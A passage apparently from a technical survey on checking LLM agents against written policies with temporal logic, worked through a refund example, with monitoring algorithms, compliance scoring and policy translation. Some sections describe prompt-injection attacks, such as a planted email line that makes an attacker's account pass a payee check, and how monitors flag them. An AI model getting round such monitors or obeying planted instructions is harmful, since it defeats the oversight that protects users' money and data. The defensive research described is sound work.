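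The clause requires an approval "for that order", so the formula has to carry the order number from the refund back to the approval. It should carry the amount as well:

G ∀o ∀m ((refund(o, m) ∧ m > 100) → O ∃a (approval(o, a) ∧ a ≥ m))

The formula requires that whenever the agent refunds an amount m above $100 on an order o, an approval for o of at least m came earlier. Step 3 satisfies this because the approval for A17 was for exactly $150. Step 5 violates it because the run contains no approval for B22. Kekatos and colleagues propose a stricter link for payments, in which the approval names the exact payee and amount.

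The corrected formula still allows one approval to serve many times. On an order worth $500, an approval for $150 would cover three refunds of $150. If the shop means each approval for a single refund, "since" can express that. Let large(o) mean that the current event is a refund above $100 on order o:

G ∀o ∀m ((refund(o, m) ∧ m > 100) → Y (¬large(o) S ∃a (approval(o, a) ∧ a ≥ m)))

A sufficient approval must come before the refund, with no other large refund on that order in between. Neither version stops an agent from splitting $180 into two refunds of $90. The written policy also permits this, though that may not have been intended.

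For the amount clause, a counter adds up the refunds on each order:

G ∀o (refunded(o) ≤ paid(o))

The run satisfies it. But if the counter starts at zero in every session, next week's further $100 refund on A17 also passes. The formula is right for each trace, but each trace covers too little of the order's history. The shop could load the earlier refunds when the agent looks up the order, or treat everything that happens to one order as a single trace.

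The confirmation clause looks like a simple response:

G(refund → F email)

The email at step 6 follows the refunds at steps 3 and 5. It satisfies the formula for both, because F requires only that an email follows, not a separate email for each refund. Ten refunds followed by one email would also pass, as would two refunds followed by an advertising email.

Did the policy mean that? "Confirm each refund to the customer" rules out the advertisement, at least. A second version requires an email about the particular order:

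G ∀o (refund(o) → F email_about(o))

One email can still serve for both refunds if it names both orders. If it says only "both refunds are done", a predicate that searches for order numbers fails it. A third version forbids another refund until the email for the last one has gone out:

G(refund → X (¬refund U email))

DECLARE calls this form alternate response. *Property Specification Pattern Notes* describe the general idea, where a response must follow a trigger and some event must not occur between them. Step 5 violates this version, which would also force the agent to write two emails where most customers would prefer one. The second version is probably closest to what the shop wants.

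### Formulas that hold because nothing happened

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a run with no refunds satisfies every version of the approval clause. Logicians say that the clause holds vacuously. The run should pass, but the pass is not evidence that the agent asks for approval. Vacuous passes also hide mistakes in the specification. If someone misspells the name of the refund tool, the predicate is false at every event and every run passes.

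Quantifiers behave the same way. Elkoussy and Perez define "for all" as true and "there exists" as false when there is nothing to range over. An answer that contains no names therefore passes their rule that every name in an answer must appear in some tool result. They score correctness separately, so passing this rule does not make an answer count as correct.

Two formulas with the same English description can differ on exactly these runs. Xiao and colleagues write a refund contract with the strong until, ¬refund U approval, which forbids refunds before an approval and requires the approval to occur. A session in which a customer only asks about opening hours contains no refund and no approval, so it fails. It passes if the weak until, W, replaces U. The "Before" predicate of Elkoussy and Perez is also false if either call is missing, so a run without refunds fails that check too.

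Their definitions can make a formula ignore the order of events. In their appendix, the built-in predicates test the whole trace rather than the current event. If "search" in G(search → F cite) is their predicate Called(search), it is true at every position of any run that contains a search. The formula checks only that a run with a search also has a citation somewhere, even if the citation comes before the search. Users who want to check the order must use one of the ordering predicates or write their own predicate, which does receive the position.

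A simple precaution is to report how often the first half of the implication was true alongside each verdict. If a rule about refunds passes on traces with 0 refunds, the traces never tested it, so that result is much weaker than a pass with 40 refunds.

### Quantifiers over data

Plain LTLf works with a fixed, finite list of predicates. Without ∀o, the approval clause would need a separate formula for each order number, and the shop can't know future order numbers in advance. Elkoussy and Perez's program finds every order in the recorded trace, substitutes each one into the formula, and checks the copies separately. Quantifiers can be nested to express rules such as "the agent eventually writes back every file it reads".

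Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) instead includes quantifiers over data in the logic itself. Kekatos and colleagues use it through an existing monitor called MonPoly. Besides the rule on known payees, they wrote one that flags an email only if the recipient never appeared in a directory field of an earlier tool result. On AgentDojo's office tasks with GPT-4o (2024), a broader rule that flags every email flagged seven of 46 harmless runs, and the narrower rule flagged five. The share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 42.5% to 39.2%. A difference of two harmless runs is too small to show much, but across all the models in the collection the narrower rule flagged 37 fewer of 1,376 harmless runs. It can't flag any run that the broader rule doesn't, because it only adds a condition to that rule.

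Quantifiers can also connect a value to the place it came from. A planted line in an email could make an attacker's account look like a known payee. The researchers closed that gap by redefining "known":

known(p) ↔ O(lookup(t) ∧ X result(t, p))

A payee p now counts as known only if the agent made a lookup t and the next event returned p as the answer to t. In the paper's tests, one planted line cleared 94% of the flagged banking runs under the old definition and none under the new one. The rule flagged the same attacks and the same harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still evade the rule.

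A formula in this literature may express either a rule or its violation, so it helps to check which. MonPoly reports the moments at which a formula is true, so its users write the violation: transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known_payee(p). Kekatos and colleagues print this formula with "always, for all p" in front. Read as a requirement, that version would mean that every payee must receive an unvetted transfer at every moment.

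How much the richer logic adds is debatable. Xiao and colleagues leave data and arithmetic to their predicates, so the formula remains plain LTLf. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a rule engine with memory could also implement their payee check. But quantifiers put the link between approval and order in the formula, where a reader can see it, while a predicate such as "order matches approved order" leaves it in the code that maintains the stored value. The formula then looks equally correct whether that code keeps one approval or one per order.

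### Time windows

LTLf operators measure time only by counting events. They can easily express "within three steps", but they can't measure an agent's overnight wait for a reply, because the agent takes no steps during it. MFOTL attaches a clock time to each event and an interval to each operator, so O[0,24] φ means that φ was true at some point in the last 24 hours.

Kekatos and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that an agent may export data only with recent consent. In their log, the user consents at hour 0 and again at hour 50, and the agent makes the same export three times:

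| Export at hour | Latest consent | Age of consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | hour 0 | 12 hours | pass |
| 48 | hour 0 | 48 hours | violation |
| 60 | hour 50 | 10 hours | pass |

Without the window, O consent would hold all three times. The paper describes the rule as requiring consent "less than 24 h old", but the interval [0,24] includes 24, so consent exactly 24 hours old passes.

Another rule allows at most two commands to a device in six hours. The log has commands at hours 0, 2 and 5, and MonPoly reports a violation at hour 5. The formula counts distinct values within the window, so each command needs its own number; otherwise, two identical commands would count as one.

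The researchers wrote these logs themselves because the public benchmarks contain no clock times. The examples show that the logic can express such policies, but they do not measure how often agents break them. Xiao and colleagues' elapsed-time predicate is simpler, but they treat it as an addition to their software and leave time out of their formal model.

### Whose fault: assumptions and guarantees

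An agent can break a rule because a system it depends on failed. Suppose the shop requires the agent to keep refunds within the limit that a policy service returns, and the service returns nothing. Xiao and colleagues handle such cases with assume-guarantee contracts, an idea from the design of engineered systems. A contract has two formulas, an assumption A about the agent's environment and a guarantee G about what the agent does in return (G here names a formula, not the operator "always"). The environment includes tool results, user input and permissions, while the agent's behaviour includes the calls it makes, their arguments and how many it makes.

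A run satisfies the contract if it satisfies A → G. When the run has ended, there are three possible outcomes:

- The assumption failed, and the checker attributes the fault to the environment.
- The assumption held and the guarantee failed, and the checker attributes the fault to the agent.
- Both held.

In the example, the assumption is that the service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that refunds stay within the authorised limit. If the service fails to supply valid data, the report attributes the failure to the service.

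But the contract is an implication, so it too can hold vacuously. Suppose the shop put its whole refund policy into one contract and assumed that every lookup returns a price. A single failed lookup on A17 would make the assumption false, and the unapproved refund on B22 would no longer violate the contract. Writing a separate contract for each clause limits this problem. Xiao and colleagues also distinguish assumptions from triggers. A refund request is a trigger and belongs inside the guarantee, because it creates a duty. If it were in the assumption, the contract would require nothing of the agent when there was no request. Their system reports a failed assumption separately, and in a live run it blocks the event that broke the assumption.

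Assumptions can also make a property too lenient. Tool results come from the environment, so someone could assume that none of them contains an attacker's instructions. An agent that obeyed a planted instruction would then still satisfy the property. Hostile input is the case that matters for a security rule, so the guarantee has to hold despite it.

### Limits of expression

Plain LTLf can't compare two counts that may grow without limit, as in "at least as many emails as refunds". *SoK* gives the example that past-time logic can express "a drift alarm fires within k steps" but not a cap on the rate of false positives over a rolling window, because the logic has no arithmetic. Such a cap needs an extension that can add up values, or a language for streams of numbers. Rates across many runs are harder still to express, because each of these formulas is evaluated on a single run.

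Logics that only look back have trouble with duties. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues say that their framework for military agents cannot express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", since none of its rules refers to the future. On a finished trace there is a way round this. An event that marks the end of the session turns the confirmation clause into a statement about the past:

G(end → ¬(¬email S refund))

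When the session ends, there must be no refund without an email since. The verdict comes only at the end.

The same researchers argue that a first-order temporal specification cannot in general express rules about location. Their example is an agent that organises medical evacuations and handles casualty records. The records are on computers in different organisations, and the agent can open one-way channels between these computers. One rule forbids a record with casualty details from being outside the medical organisations, or on any computer from which open channels lead outside them. If the agent opens a channel from the record's computer to a non-medical partner's computer, it breaks the rule immediately, even though the record has not moved.

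To check the rule, a monitor must determine whether any chain of channels leads out. Let E(x, y) mean that a channel runs from x to y. A chain of two channels from x to y is written ∃z (E(x, z) ∧ E(z, y)), and each additional channel requires another intermediate computer. A formula has a fixed length and can describe chains only up to some fixed length, but a network can always contain longer ones. The researchers conclude that no single MFOTL formula over these predicates is correct for networks of every size. They exclude logics with recursion from this claim, since those can express the rule.

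The paper acknowledges that this matters little for a small network. If the network never changes, the property's author can list every possible path. But the agent opens channels during the run, so a list made at the start goes out of date. A formula that refers to the current channels avoids this problem, provided somebody fixes the maximum number of computers in advance. For a network of known size, the paper calls the choice a question of engineering rather than expressiveness.

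Physical distance raises similar problems. Another rule requires a landing site to be at least 4 km from a threat, measured along paths that avoid terrain that hides the aircraft. A site 3 km away over open ground violates the rule, but a site 2.5 km away is acceptable if the only route to it runs through such terrain. A formula that compared straight-line distances would reject both sites.

An author can also keep the formula simple and leave the search to a predicate. A program recomputes the open paths whenever a channel changes and supplies one truth value, exposed(r), for each record. The rule is then G ∀r ¬exposed(r), an ordinary absence property. This moves the part of the rule that is easiest to get wrong into the program that computes exposed(r). Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues divide the work in much the same way, using a separate spatial monitor to run a shortest-path search.

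## Running the check on finished and unfinished traces

The most direct checker applies the operators' definitions as written. Elkoussy and Perez use a recursive function that takes a formula and a position in the trace. To evaluate F email at step 3, it tries steps 3, 4, 5 and so on until it finds an email. For G(refund → F email), it starts this search at every refund, so the work can grow with the square of the trace's length. That hardly matters in their benchmark, where an agent may make at most 60 calls.

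Working backwards is quicker by hand. F email is true at an event if the event is an email or F email is true at the next event, so you can start at the last row of the table of truth values and fill in the column upwards. In the refund run, the email at step 6 makes F email true at all six steps. Working backwards requires the whole trace, though. The next three methods read events in order, so they also work while the agent is still running.

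### Compiling the formula to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the current event. Some states are accepting, and a trace satisfies the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state when the trace ends. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind. For "no refund before an approval", ¬refund W approval, three states are enough:

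- **Waiting** (accepting) is the start state. An approval leads to Cleared, a refund leads to Violated, and any other event changes nothing.
- **Cleared** (accepting) has no way out.
- **Violated** (not accepting) has no way out either.

On the trace "lookup, refund, approval", the automaton stays in Waiting after the lookup, moves to Violated at the refund, and remains there after the approval. If the agent gets the approval before the refund, the automaton is in Cleared when the refund arrives, and the trace passes.

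The six-step refund run also passes, because the approval for A17 moves the automaton to Cleared at step 2. None of the three states records which order the approval was for.

The monitor does one lookup in the transition table for each event and has to remember only its current state. Building the table can take much more computation. With n predicates, an event can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, and in the worst case the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The usual forms of property need few states. For example, the response property G(refund → F email) needs two, one for "nothing owed" and one for "email owed".

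### Rewriting the formula after each event

Formula progression avoids building the automaton. After each event, the program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, in *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, do this with equations that split each operator into a part about now and a part about the next event:

- G φ = φ ∧ X G φ
- F φ = φ ∨ X F φ
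- φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))

The program fills in the truth values for the current event, simplifies, and strips the X from whatever is left. Let R stand for the response property G(refund → F email). The refund run then goes as follows:

| Step | Event | Obligation left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up A17 | R |
| 2 | approval, A17 | R |
| 3 | refund, A17 | F email ∧ R |
| 4 | look up B22 | F email ∧ R |
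| 5 | refund, B22 | F email ∧ R |
| 6 | send email | R |

Step 5 adds a second F email, which the program merges with the first because φ ∧ φ is the same as φ. Without that simplification, the formula would grow with every unconfirmed refund.

When the trace ends, the program replaces each remaining "always" or "weak-until" with true, and each remaining "eventually" or "until" with false. Only R is left after step 6, so the run passes. If the session had ended after step 5, F email would have become false and the run would have failed.

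Past operators need even less work. O approval is true now if approval is true now or O approval was true at the previous event, so the monitor carries one truth value forward and never has to reread the trace. Likewise, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous event.

Barringer and colleagues prove that, for a formula of size m, the stored formula's size is at most on the order of m·2ᵐ, and processing one event takes time on the order of m²·2²ᵐ. Neither bound depends on the length of the trace. The bounds overestimate what simple rules need, and the example above never stores more than two parts. In a test on a planetary rover's control software, about 35,000 lines of C++, EAGLE found a previously unknown error on its first run, in which one task had not detected that another had ended too early.

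ContrAgent also uses progression. Xiao and colleagues measured a median of 0.005 milliseconds per call with one contract, 0.10 milliseconds on SOPBench with 38 to 65 contracts, and 0.16 milliseconds on AgentDojo with 8 to 14 contracts. These times include evaluating the predicates. AgentDojo was probably slower despite having fewer contracts because its predicates search tool outputs for copied values.

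Progression can report a violation late. Suppose a contract requires an email after each refund and forbids all emails once the fraud team has frozen the account. If the agent makes a refund and the team freezes the account before the agent sends the email, no continuation can satisfy the contract. The automaton detects this at once, because it can no longer reach an accepting state. The rewritten formula contains F email ∧ G ¬email, and a simplifier that does not detect the contradiction will keep it until the agent sends an email or the session ends. If the shop had written the two rules as separate contracts, even an exact checker would miss the problem at the freeze, because each rule can still be satisfied on its own.

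### Keeping a table of the data

The corrected approval clause requires every refund to have an earlier approval for the same order, of at least the refunded amount. To catch the refund on B22, the monitor therefore keeps a table of the largest approval so far for each order. It can discard smaller approvals, since a refund meets the clause if any earlier approval for its order was large enough.

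| Step | Event | Table afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up A17, $180 | empty | no check needed |
| 2 | approval, A17, $150 | A17: $150 | no check needed |
| 3 | refund, A17, $150 | A17: $150 | pass, 150 ≥ 150 |
| 4 | look up B22, $240 | A17: $150 | no check needed |
| 5 | refund, B22, $150 | A17: $150 | violation, no row for B22 |
| 6 | send email | A17: $150 | no check needed |

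If each approval should cover only one refund, the monitor deletes an order's row after each refund above $100 on that order. The confirmation clause instead needs a table of orders still awaiting a confirmation email. Step 3 adds A17 and step 5 adds B22, and the monitor removes an order's row when an email names that order.

With a hash table, each event takes roughly constant time, because the monitor accesses only the row for that event's order. Memory grows with the number of orders that have a row. A rule that links two kinds of data, such as customers and files, may need a row for every pair. Elkoussy and Perez instead copy the formula for every value, so 40 orders require 40 copies, and two nested quantifiers over the same orders require 1,600. Their method also needs the full list of values, which may still grow while the trace is running.

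The table grows without bound if new values keep arriving and the property may refer back to any of them. This is rarely a problem within one session, but if an agent runs for months under the rule "pay only known payees", the monitor has to store every payee so far. A time window in the formula solves this by letting the monitor drop rows that are too old to matter. An event that settles a row for good, such as closing an order, also lets the monitor drop it. Deleting old rows just to save space changes the rule. If the monitor deletes approvals after 30 days and the policy sets no such limit, a proper refund 31 days after approval raises a false alarm.

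Kekatos and colleagues measured MonPoly at 52,000 to 179,000 events per second on the STAC log. The rate rose above 400,000 when they repeated the log 10 or 50 times, since start-up then took a smaller share of the time. Memory stayed between 8 and 14 megabytes throughout. We can't infer much from this about memory use with large tables, because the STAC log contains only a handful of approvals and the monitor had almost nothing to store.

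### Four verdicts for an unfinished trace

After step 3 the agent still owes a confirmation, which counts as a failure only if the session ends there. "True" and "false" alone cannot express this, so the monitor needs four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently true | No later event can violate the property. | "No refund before an approval", once an approval has come |
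| Permanently false | No later event can repair it. | The same rule, after a refund without approval |
| Currently true | It holds if the session ends now, but may fail later. | The same rule, before any approval or refund |
| Currently false | It fails if the session ends now, but may hold later. | "An email follows every refund", after step 3 |

If a single "undecided" replaced the last two, we couldn't tell whether the agent still owes an action, which matters when the session is about to close. For the response property, the answer would be "undecided" both at step 2, when the agent owes nothing, and at step 3, when it owes an email.

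The verdict on a property can change as the trace grows. "The agent sends exactly one email" is currently false at the start, currently true after one email, and permanently false after two. A checker that treated every unfinished trace as finished would report a violation before the agent had done anything.

The verdict depends on the automaton's current state and the states reachable from it. If the current state is accepting, the property is permanently true when every reachable state is also accepting, and currently true otherwise. If the current state is not accepting, the property is permanently false when no accepting state is reachable, and currently false otherwise. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) first builds four automata, one per verdict, and then proves that a single automaton holds the information needed for all four.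 In practice, each state gets its label once, before monitoring starts. In the automaton for the approval rule, Waiting is labelled "currently true", Cleared "permanently true" and Violated "permanently false".

The two states of the response property can each reach the other, so its verdict is never permanent while the run lasts.

Xiao and colleagues compute the four verdicts for both the assumption and the guarantee of a contract, and combine them into one of three values. The contract is IDLE if the assumption is permanently false. It is FAIL if the guarantee is permanently false and the assumption is not. Otherwise it is ACTIVE, whether or not an obligation is outstanding, so anyone who reads ACTIVE as "all is well" will overlook missing confirmations.

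### When the session ends

At the end of the session, "currently true" becomes true and "currently false" becomes false. ContrAgent first sends the agent a message requesting the missing action for each guarantee that is still pending. If the agent does not perform it, the contract fails.

In *MENTOR* (2026), a system that sits between an agent and its tools, the agent ends the session by calling "done". This call can serve as the end-of-session event in the past-time version of the confirmation clause. The monitor receives it before the session closes, so the agent can still send the email.

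This works only if every session ends with that call. After a crash, or when the customer stops replying, there is no "done" call, so the software around the agent has to mark the session as finished, usually after a time limit. If the limit is too short, the monitor will report a missing email that the agent was about to send.

### When online and offline checks agree

A team may check the same contracts during a session and again over the stored log. Xiao and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that the two checks agree on whether the agent broke a rule if the finished trace satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is a safety property. Under these conditions, the contract fails at the end of the trace exactly when it failed at some point during the run.

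To prove this, suppose the finished trace violates the guarantee. Because the guarantee is a safety property, some beginning of the trace already made it permanently false. The assumption was not permanently false then, because the finished trace satisfies it, so the contract's value was FAIL at that point. Conversely, if the guarantee became permanently false during the run, every continuation violates it, including the one that took place.

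Without the safety condition, the online monitor never reports FAIL for a missing email during the run, but the offline check does. Response properties therefore need a separate check when the session closes.

If a contract's assumption covers the whole session, the offline check can attribute an agent's mistake to a fault in the environment that happened later. Suppose the contract assumes that the price service works throughout the session, and guarantees that no refund exceeds the price. The agent refunds too much at step 5, and the online monitor reports FAIL. At step 8 the service breaks down. The finished trace now violates the assumption, so the offline check attributes the failure to the environment, even though the service was working when the agent made its mistake. Assuming only that the service works at the time of each refund would avoid this.

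The proposition applies to exact verdicts, not to the late reports that progression can produce. It assumes that both checks read the same events in the same order.

### Turning violations into a score

A verdict of "violated" is the same for a run that broke one rule and a run that broke ten. Elkoussy and Perez therefore give each constraint a weight and define a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

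The score is 1 if the run violates nothing and 0 if it violates everything. They sort their constraints into six layers, each with its own weight. Applied to a refund procedure with one constraint per layer, these are:

| Layer | Constraint for the refund agent | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | It calls the refund tool, not the store-credit tool. | 2.0 |
| Arguments from the prompt | It looks up the order the customer named. | 1.5 |
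| Whole sequence | Lookup, approval, refund and email come in that order. | 4.0 |
| Order of a pair | The approval comes before the refund. | 3.0 |
| Number of calls | It makes exactly one refund. | 3.0 |
| Exact arguments | It refunds the right amount. | 1.0 |

The weights add up to 14.5. Suppose that in one run the agent makes the refund first and gets the approval afterwards. This violates the whole sequence and the order of the pair, so the score is 1 − 7/14.5 = 0.52. In another run, everything happens in the right order but the agent refunds $510 instead of $150. Only the last constraint fails, and the score is 1 − 1/14.5 = 0.93. Other weights give different results:

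| Weights | Late approval | Wrong amount |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| All equal | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Exact arguments raised from 1 to 10 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The last row reverses the ranking. Which run was worse is a question for the shop, and the formula can't answer it.

Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight for a good reason. The tools in their benchmark do arithmetic, and one early slip makes many later arguments wrong, so equal weights could push the score towards zero for a run that followed the procedure. That reason does not justify a shop in treating a wrong refund as minor.

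A layer with more constraints also counts for more in the score. In the experiments, constraints on the order of pairs accounted for 55 to 77% of the lost weight, even though a single constraint on the whole sequence weighs more, probably because a long procedure contains many pairs. An average can also hide a weak layer. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the seven models tested, had a mean score of 0.91 but passed only 62% of the checks on the whole sequence. It is safer to report the result for each constraint beside the score, and to exclude from the average any rule that no run may break.

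### Monitoring engines and their cross-check

Nobody has to write these algorithms from scratch, since several engines already exist. Kekatos and colleagues compare them by the kinds of property they decide:

| Engine | What it decides | Limits for agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | first-order formulas with time windows and counting | accepts only formulas whose answers it can list |
| VeriMon | the same kind of formula, with a machine-checked algorithm | as for MonPoly |
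| DejaVu | first-order formulas about the past | no time windows without an extension |
| RTLola, TeSSLa | numeric computations over streams of values | weaker at matching arbitrary names across events |

MonPoly has this restriction because it reports every value that makes the formula true, which is possible only if there are finitely many. It can list the payees who received a transfer and were not known before, but not all payees who are not known, because any string of characters might be one. A rule writer therefore starts from an event, such as the transfer, and adds the negative condition to it.

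MonPoly is the natural choice among these for matching orders, payees and approvals. A stream monitor suits a rule about an average or a rate, such as the agent's spending over the past hour. The rules without clock times can run on any of the first three.

Kekatos and colleagues used that overlap to check their results on STAC. They ran the rule "no risky action without an earlier approval" in MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and their own reference monitor. All four flagged the same 347 of the 483 attack chains.

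The agreement is good evidence that the reference monitor evaluates this formula correctly. DejaVu is the most informative comparison because another group developed it and it uses a different decision procedure, based on compact diagrams of truth values. VeriMon's algorithm has a correctness proof checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, but VeriMon runs as an option within MonPoly, so those two tools are less independent of each other.

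However, all four engines read events from the same abstraction, so any error in it affects all of them. All four missed the same 136 chains, nearly all of which end in an action that the abstraction does not class as risky, such as changing a calendar entry. Their agreement also does not show whether the rule was the right one to write, which has to be judged by accuracy on labelled runs.

The STAC log is also an easy test for a temporal engine. MonPoly reports a violation at 347 of its 357 time points, so a faulty program that ignored approvals could differ from the correct result at no more than ten points.

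The researchers tested the operators harder on 1,400 traces that they generated for seven policies, with cases on either side of each time limit. MonPoly gave the expected verdict on all of them. They also altered traces and checked whether the verdict changed as expected. For example, adding an irrelevant event should not change the verdict, but moving an approval outside its time window should. MonPoly passed all 780 of these tests. Anyone who writes a checker can use the same technique, because it requires knowing only whether a change should affect the verdict, not the right verdict for the original trace.

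### Temporal expressions as regression tests

A team that changes an agent's model or prompt wants to know whether the change broke anything. Comparing the new answers with the old ones word for word is unreliable, because a model may phrase the same answer differently each time. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (Sheffler, 2025) instead compares the order of tool calls, using a method borrowed from computer chip testing.

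The test system was a tutorial example from Google's Agent Development Kit, with three agents. A Weather agent answers questions about the weather and hands greetings and farewells over to two other agents. Sheffler drew the permitted steps as a graph with five states, but argued that turning the whole graph into a test would often specify too much. Three shorter expressions cover the parts that matter:

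- After a transfer to the Greeting agent, the next call says hello, and the one after that transfers back to the Weather agent.
- After a transfer to the Farewell agent, the next call says goodbye, and the one after that transfers back.
- After a transfer to the Weather agent, the next call gets the weather or transfers to one of the other two agents.

In LTLf, the expression for greetings would be

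G(to_greeting → X(say_hello ∧ X to_weather))

The Python package Oroboro evaluates the expressions before each tool call. When an expression fails, the package prints the events at which each part of it began and ended, so the developer can see which step was wrong.

Sheffler ran the same two-line conversation ten times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, and no expression failed. When the Greeting and Farewell agents used Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, three of ten runs failed. In the failure shown in the paper, the Greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself instead of to the Weather agent. Oroboro reported this mistake as two failures because the wrong transfer also counted as a new transfer to the Greeting agent, and no hello followed it. The user still got the correct weather after asking again, so a test of the final answer would have passed.

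Ten runs per configuration are enough to find this fault, but too few to show that the smaller model is less reliable. If both configurations were equally reliable and three of the 20 runs failed, all three failures would come from the same configuration about one time in five.

The conversation also contains no farewell, so the run never triggered the expression about farewells, even though it went as intended. A regression test needs a script that triggers every rule and a decision about how to treat unfinished expressions. If the user leaves just after control returns to the Weather agent, Oroboro cannot decide the third expression because no further event arrives. An LTLf checker that uses the strong next would count that run as a failure, though the agent did nothing wrong.

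## Turning a written policy into formulas

Someone has to translate a written rule into a formula before a monitor can check it. The hardest part is usually deciding what the policy means, and the person who can decide that rarely reads temporal logic.

### From sentence to formula

The translation takes six steps:

1. Split the text into clauses that a run can break separately.
2. Find each clause's trigger, duty and exceptions.
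3. Decide whether the trace can settle the clause.
4. Choose a form, such as precedence or response.
5. Bind each term to a predicate.
6. Put the formula back into plain words and show it to whoever owns the policy.

**Splitting.** τ²-bench is a customer-service benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks. One sentence of its airline policy prohibits the agent from making more than one tool call at a time and from writing to the user in the same message as a call. An agent can break either rule while keeping the other. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) compared three models and found that only GPT-4.1 made several calls at once, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most likely to combine a call with text. A single property for the whole sentence would report the same violation for both models.

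A policy clause has a trigger, a duty and sometimes exceptions. The trigger is the situation in which the clause applies, and the duty is what the agent must then do or avoid. Exceptions often appear elsewhere in the document, so it helps to search the whole text for each term before writing a formula. It also matters whether the clause is mandatory or only advice. In 11 cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out a sum in its reply although the policy required a calculator tool, and it is unclear whether that is a violation if the sum is right. Sharma and colleagues want policies to separate mandatory rules from optional guidance, since long prompts usually don't make clear which is which.

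Some policy clauses depend on database facts that no tool call records. Xiao and colleagues left these clauses out of their library for τ²-bench, which holds the 37 rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and call order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that can check such clauses because its formulas can query the database before a call, for example to find out who owns an order.

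They also gave the agent an extra tool, which records that the user agreed to a named action on a named order. A formula can then require this record before a cancellation. But the agent calls the tool, so the record shows only that the agent reported the user's consent. Anyone relying on these records should compare a sample of them with what users wrote.

A word can easily get lost when you translate a sentence into a predicate. One retail policy in Kamath and colleagues requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their condition is true if the payment method matches the order's, or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but nothing in it corresponds to "existing". The formula accepts any identifier containing that text, even one that belongs to another customer's card or to no card at all, though the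 refund tool may well reject it.

A formula can also require more than the sentence it translates. The same policy tells the agent to confirm the user's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before any task. In the researchers' first example, the formula covers only the tool that fetches order details and accepts only the email lookup. It also requires that the order exist and belong to the user who was looked up. The ownership condition is sensible, but the policy sentence doesn't include it, so the policy's owner should get to see it.

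### The four refund clauses

Applied to the refund policy, steps 2 to 4 give:

| Clause | Trigger | Duty | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | a refund above $100 | a supervisor has approved it for that order | precedence |
| Amount | any refund | the refund stays within what the customer paid | numeric bound |
| Confirmation | any refund | the customer hears about it | response |
| Pressure | any message to the customer | the message applies no pressure | absence |

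The policy lists no exceptions, but there are probably some that nobody wrote down. For instance, a supervisor who takes over a case and tells the agent to refund $300 may not think of that as an "approval".

**Approval.** Does the $100 limit apply to each refund, to everything refunded on one order, or to everything refunded to one customer? The three readings differ on short runs in which nobody approved anything:

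| Refunds to one customer | Limit per refund | Limit per order | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 and $90 on A17 | pass | violation | violation |
| $60 on A17, $60 on B22 | pass | pass | violation |
| $150 on B22 | violation | violation | violation |

The wording favours the limit per refund, since the clause speaks of "a refund above $100". A limit per order is probably closer to the purpose, because otherwise an agent could avoid supervision by paying in instalments. To write that version, let total(o, t) mean that the current event is a refund on order o and brings the sum refunded on it to t:

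G ∀o ∀t ((total(o, t) ∧ t > 100) → O ∃a (approval(o, a) ∧ a ≥ t))

The variable t stores the sum so that the formula can compare it with the earlier approval. If the formula instead used a running counter inside O, it would compare the approval with the sum refunded by the time of the approval. That sum is usually zero, so any approval would pass.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor approves a running total. Suppose the supervisor approves $150, the agent refunds it, and the supervisor then approves another $50 on the same order. The second refund brings the total to $200, which is more than either approval, so the monitor reports a violation. If supervisors approve each refund separately, the formula should compare the total refunded with the sum of the approvals.

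**Amount.** A refund of $200 on A17 exceeds that order's $180 price, but it doesn't exceed what "the customer paid", read literally, because the two orders together cost $420. Most shops would want a per-order limit, which the counter in the earlier formula enforces. The formula also has to specify which amount it binds, because the lookup may return several, such as the list price, the discounted price, and the total with delivery. If the predicate uses the list price, a customer who bought at half price can get twice their money back without a violation.

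**Confirmation.** The clause leaves open whether one email can cover two refunds. It also doesn't mention email, so a message in the chat may be enough. The formula should be triggered only by a refund call whose result is success. If the payment system rejects the refund on B22, a formula triggered by the call alone would still require a confirmation, which would be false.

Tool names, arguments and call order aren't enough to show whether an agent followed the clause on pressure. The clause should stay on the list, marked as needing another kind of test, so that nobody takes a report with no violations as evidence that the agent followed it.

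The last step is the review. A literal rendering of the approval formula ("always, for every order and every total, if …") helps a supervisor very little. This version is easier to judge:

> If a refund brings an order's total refunds above $100, a supervisor must already have approved at least that total for the same order. Two refunds of $50 on one order need no approval.

The second sentence follows from the first, but a supervisor is more likely to object to it if the rule is wrong. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) looks at two other aids for reviewers who don't know the logic. A model can write a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to a part of the formula, and the program ltl2timeline can draw the formula as a timeline. It is safer to give the model only the formula, because a model that also sees the original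 requirement can simply paraphrase it, and the explanation will sound right even if the formula is wrong.

### A template first, then the terms

Xiao and colleagues divide the drafting between a model and an ordinary program. The model reads a requirement and writes a formula with placeholders in it. For "no refund before an approval", this could be

(¬p₁ U p₂) ∨ G ¬p₁

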